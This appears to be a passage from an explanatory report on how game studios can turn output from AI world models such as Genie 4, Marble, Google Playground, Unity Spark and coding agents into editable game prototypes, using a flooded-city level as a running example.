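When a session ends, the studio has at most a recording with stereo sound. Genie 4 doesn't build a lasting 3D scene behind the picture, and nobody can re-enter a closed session. For the flooded city, the studio would have no tower model to open in 3D software, no level file listing where the towers stand, and no code for the grappling hook.

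### What is left of the flooded city

A developer can still use the recording in a game, for example by playing twenty seconds of it on a television in a hotel room or behind the main menu. The sound is harder to reuse because the gulls, wind and waves share one stereo track. In an engine, each would be a separate file, so the waves could get louder as the player swings down towards the water.

The team has to rebuild anything the player can touch from scratch. For the hotel, an artist can pause the recording and copy the building's shape, but the video contains no measurements, and the hotel has two more floors at the end than at the start. The artist has to pick a height, build the model, add concrete and glass textures, and usually make simpler versions for the engine to draw when the hotel is far away. Someone also has to add a collision shape, an invisible outline that stops the player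 from falling through the roof.

The other towers need the same treatment, and the city needs moving water, lights and separate sounds. A level designer has to place the roofs close enough together for a 20-metre rope to cross between them. An animator makes the gloved hands throw the hook, and a programmer writes the code for the rope, the controls and the save system.

Any saving therefore comes before production. Suppose a studio is choosing between three looks for the city, and an artist would need a week to model enough of each one to walk around in. Ten Genie 4 sessions for each look cost $363 in total. If the team can reject two looks based on those sessions, the artist saves two weeks of modeling. The saving is much smaller if the studio would otherwise have chosen from three paintings that took a day each.

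The team could also try to recover a 3D scene from the recording with photogrammetry software, which calculates the position of each point on an object by comparing many views of it. The method relies on the object staying the same between views, so a hotel that grows will cause errors, as will waves and reflections. Footage that slowly circles one tower in the first 45 seconds would have the best chance of working.

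Genie 3 may offer a little more. Google's November update lets it generate 360-degree panoramas, according to 凤凰网科技. A game engine can wrap a panorama around a level as a skybox, the distant background that a player never reaches. If the user can save the panorama at a high enough resolution, it could provide the flooded city's horizon, but the player couldn't land on any roofs shown in it.

### Scenes that export as 3D

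World Labs, which AMD is buying, makes a generator called Marble that produces 3D scenes users can download. Marble opened to the public in November 2025 and accepts text, pictures, a short video or a rough 3D layout.

World Labs also calls Marble a world model, but Marble generates a scene once and stores it, while Genie predicts a new frame after each key press. A hotel made with Marble therefore keeps the same number of floors no matter how often the player looks away.

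Marble's most detailed output is made of Gaussian splats. A splat is a soft, semi-transparent blob with a stored position, size, direction, colour and opacity. To show a scene, software draws a huge number of splats on top of one another, and they blend into something close to a photograph. Splats are good at showing rust, leaves and other fine detail that takes an artist a long time to model.

Game engines mostly work with meshes, which are surfaces made of connected triangles. Marble can export those too.

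| Export | What it stores | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Splats (PLY or SPZ file) | Coloured blobs | Show them as scenery, usually through a plugin |
| Coarse mesh (GLB file) | Rough surfaces | Use them as invisible floors and walls |
| Detailed mesh (GLB file) | Surfaces with colour | Show them as scenery and edit them in ordinary 3D software |
| Video | The view along a camera path | Use it in a trailer or as reference |

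A developer might load the splats for their appearance and put the coarse mesh in the same place, so that the player sees a rusty roof and stands on the invisible mesh inside it. The two don't always match, so the player can walk through a thin railing if the mesh leaves it out.

Splats are also harder to edit than a model built by hand. The scene contains no separate object for a door, only blobs that look like a door next to blobs that look like a wall. To make the door open, an artist has to cut it out, fill the hole behind it and build a working door. The splats' colours include the light of the original scene, so a flare fired at dusk won't light up the hotel without extra work. The water doesn't move either. The detailed mesh is easier to cut up and light, but it tends to lose some of the fine detail that made the splats attractive.

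Marble gives the designer some control over layout. In its Chisel tool, a user arranges walls, boxes and other simple shapes, then describes the look in text. The designer of the flooded city could use it to ask for a 13-metre gap between two roofs and then measure the result in the engine, whereas Genie 4 produces nothing that can be measured.

The game's rules still have to come from outside the generated scene. At launch, World Labs presented Marble as a source of environments that game developers would bring into Unity or Unreal and make interactive with their own code. Engine makers argue that world models will supply them with assets, and Marble fits that argument much better than Genie does.

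### Google Playground and Unity Spark

Google's own product for making games from prompts is Playground, not Genie. Google opened it on 7 October 2026, at first only to adults in the United States. Karimzadehgan (2026), in *Introducing Playground*, describes it as an experimental platform for creating, playing and sharing custom games. A user describes a game in a chat window, or starts from a genre such as trivia, tower defence or racing, and gets a game that runs in a web browser. Google Labs, in *Playground*, promises a custom game "in minutes" without coding, although users may need a subscription.

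The games on that page depend on stored facts. *Summit Swoop*, a snowboarding game, has a strict timer for score multipliers, whereas Genie 4's ski run stores neither a timer nor a score. Another Playground game is a turn-based battle between two teams of three tanks, so the program must keep track of whose turn it is.

Google and Unity announced their partnership the same day. It centers on Playground, and Unity Spark builds on Playground with an expanded set of creation tools. Unity Japan's *Google と Unity が新しい AI ゲームプラットフォームで提携* (2026), the Japanese version of the press release, promises professional game mechanics and high-quality 3D while keeping Playground's simple interface. Games will run on Unity's runtime, the part of the engine that runs a finished game. Players will be able to sign in with a Google Play Games profile for leaderboards and multiplayer matchmaking.

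Spark gets much of its art from people. It connects to the Unity Asset Store, where artists sell models, environments, effects and sounds. *Google Playground and Unity Spark will enable creators to easily generate 3D* (Takahashi, 2026) quotes a post by Unity's Matthew Bromberg: "It all begins with the game art." *Unity acquires low-poly asset creator Synty Studios to feed its generative AI* (Kerr, 2026) reported on 17 November that Unity had bought Synty, a New Zealand company with a library of more than 70,000 assets for Spark to use. Synty's models are low-poly, meaning they use few triangles and look simple and stylized.

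In Spark, a tower can therefore be an ordinary 3D model that an artist made years ago. The AI chooses the model, places it and connects it to the game's rules.

Spark was still in closed beta on 2 December, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity Spark, the firm’s AI game-making tool, is now in closed beta* (2026). Users in the United States can get in through Playground, and others have to request an invitation. The editor runs in a desktop browser, and creators can publish to Playground or to Unity Play, Unity's site for browser games. It is unclear whether a developer can later open a Spark game in the full Unity editor. A prototype that stays in the browser is much less useful to a studio as the start of a commercial game.

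Neither product appears to use Genie. Li (2026), in *Google Labs announces 'Playground' for prompt-based game creation*, lists the models behind Playground as Gemini, Nano Banana (Google's image generator) and Lyria (its music generator). The press release doesn't mention Genie either. Genie 4 also uses Gemini to plan events, so the products share a family of language models, but Google has not announced a way to turn a Genie world into a Playground or Spark game.

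Early reactions to Spark's appearance were mixed at best. In *Unity's New AI Thing Is A Soulless Joke*, Plunkett (2026) criticized the animation and lighting in the launch trailer and mocked Unity for showing a corridor shooter when the tool supposedly offers endless possibilities. This is one hostile critic's opinion of a trailer, written almost two months before the closed beta, but companies choose their best material for trailers, so the complaint about animation carries some weight. Good models from a store can still look poor together if nobody adjusts their movement and lighting.

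### Share prices on 7 October

Investors liked the partnership more than they had liked Project Genie. Unity's shares rose 4% and Roblox's fell 4%, but Moadel published those figures at 9:11 a.m. in New York, before regular trading opened, so they don't show where the shares ended the day.

According to Moadel, Roblox owns both the tools for making its games and the platform for playing them, so a rival with Google's reach threatens its main business. Take-Two sells finished games and has less to fear from a new creation tool. Unity had a particular need for something like Spark, because second-quarter revenue from its engine business grew only 2% from a year earlier, to $158 million, while advertising revenue grew 35%.

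The explanation is reasonable, but moves of 4% before the market opens are weak evidence for it. They are even weaker evidence about generated worlds, since the partnership doesn't involve any.

### Coding agents and ordinary prototypes

A team can also request a prototype from a coding agent, an AI system that writes program files, runs them and fixes the errors it finds. The prototype is ordinary code that keeps track of the game's state and usually renders the images conventionally, so a developer can read it, change it and send the same version to ten testers.

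In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an example with times and costs. One of its engineers asked Claude in one sentence to build a program for making retro-style 2D games. The program needed a level editor, a tool for drawing characters and a mode for playing the games.

A single agent finished the program in 20 minutes for $9. It looked plausible, but in play mode the characters appeared on screen and didn't respond to the controls. The engineer then gave the same request to a group of agents. One wrote a detailed plan, another built the program, and a third tested it in a browser and sent back a list of faults. This took six hours and cost $200. The engineer could now move a character around a level, although the physics still had some flaws.

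At Genie 4's reported price, $9 buys about a minute and a half of generated video and $200 buys about 33 minutes. By contrast, the studio keeps the code and can run it a thousand times at almost no extra cost. The cheaper version shows the risk of saving money on testing, because its fault was in the part of the program that a player would care about most.

The example is a limited guide to prototypes. Anthropic sells the model it tested, and building a program for making games is a larger job than prototyping a single grappling hook. The price also excludes the engineer's work on the instructions that coordinate the agents. Coding models have improved since, so a similar request would probably go better today.

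On a smaller scale, the Dutch developer Pieter Levels used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to make a rough browser flight simulator within hours in February 2025. He kept working on the same code, added multiplayer, and sold advertising space inside the game. His web development experience helped with the code, and his large online following helped with the advertising. A Genie 4 session produces no code, so a developer can't build on it this way.

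For the flooded city, an agent could write the grey-box version of the rope swing and store the rope's length as a single number that the designer can adjust between tests.

### What Roblox counted as AI use

In October 2026, more than 80% of Roblox's top 100 games, ranked by hours played, used AI to speed up their creation, according to the company's 29 October results, as reported by Takahashi (2026).

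The figure doesn't separate a developer who asked an assistant to fix one script from a team that had AI write most of its game. Many of the most popular Roblox games are also several years old, so AI probably helped update them rather than create them.

Other figures in the same results suggest that creators are using AI more heavily. Top creators have tripled the time they spend in AI tools since the second quarter. Daily use of Roblox's MCP server has risen almost fivefold. This server lets AI assistants such as Claude and Cursor work directly in Roblox Studio, the company's editor. By the end of September, a game made almost entirely with AI had reached the top 10 by simultaneous players.

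This is good evidence that AI tools can help make games that many people play. Takahashi concludes that Roblox's players either support AI or don't care about it, but many may not know which games used it.

None of this is evidence about world models, because an assistant connected to Roblox Studio changes scripts and objects inside a conventional game platform. Roblox's engine then runs the rules, stores each player's progress and draws the picture. A game could count towards the 80% without containing any frames from a model like Genie 4. If anything, the figure supports the view that AI will make engines easier to use, since every game in the ranking runs on one.

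### Comparing what a studio can keep

The routes differ most in what a designer can change afterwards. The table includes a Genie 4 session for comparison.

| Route | Editing afterwards | Repeatability | Visual quality | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 session | Only as recorded video | A new session produces a different place | Detailed, but drifts within two minutes | Writing prompts |
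| Marble export | Possible, but an artist has to separate the objects | The place stays the same | Detailed, but mostly static | Some experience with 3D software and an engine |
| Playground or Unity Spark | Through prompts in a browser | Players share one published game | Simple in Playground; depends on store assets in Spark | No coding |
| Coding agent | Full access to the code | Every tester gets the same version | Often plain until someone adds art | Enough programming knowledge to find faults |

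The judgements about visual quality are the least certain because they come from demonstrations of different scenes. Skill is also hard to compare. Anyone can start a Playground game, but someone who has never designed a game may not notice that its difficulty rises too quickly.

A studio can combine these tools. The designer of the flooded city could save a sharp frame from early in a Genie 4 session and use it as Marble's starting image for a 3D scene. The splats could supply the distant skyline, where nobody will notice that the water is still. A coding agent could write the code for the rope, and the level designer could use grey boxes for the nearby roofs until an artist replaces them with proper models.

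The designer's own painting of the view from the hotel might be a better starting picture than the Genie 4 frame, because the studio clearly owns the painting. With either picture, Marble has to generate the sides of the towers that the picture doesn't show. An artist should check those sides before the level designer puts a landing spot on one.
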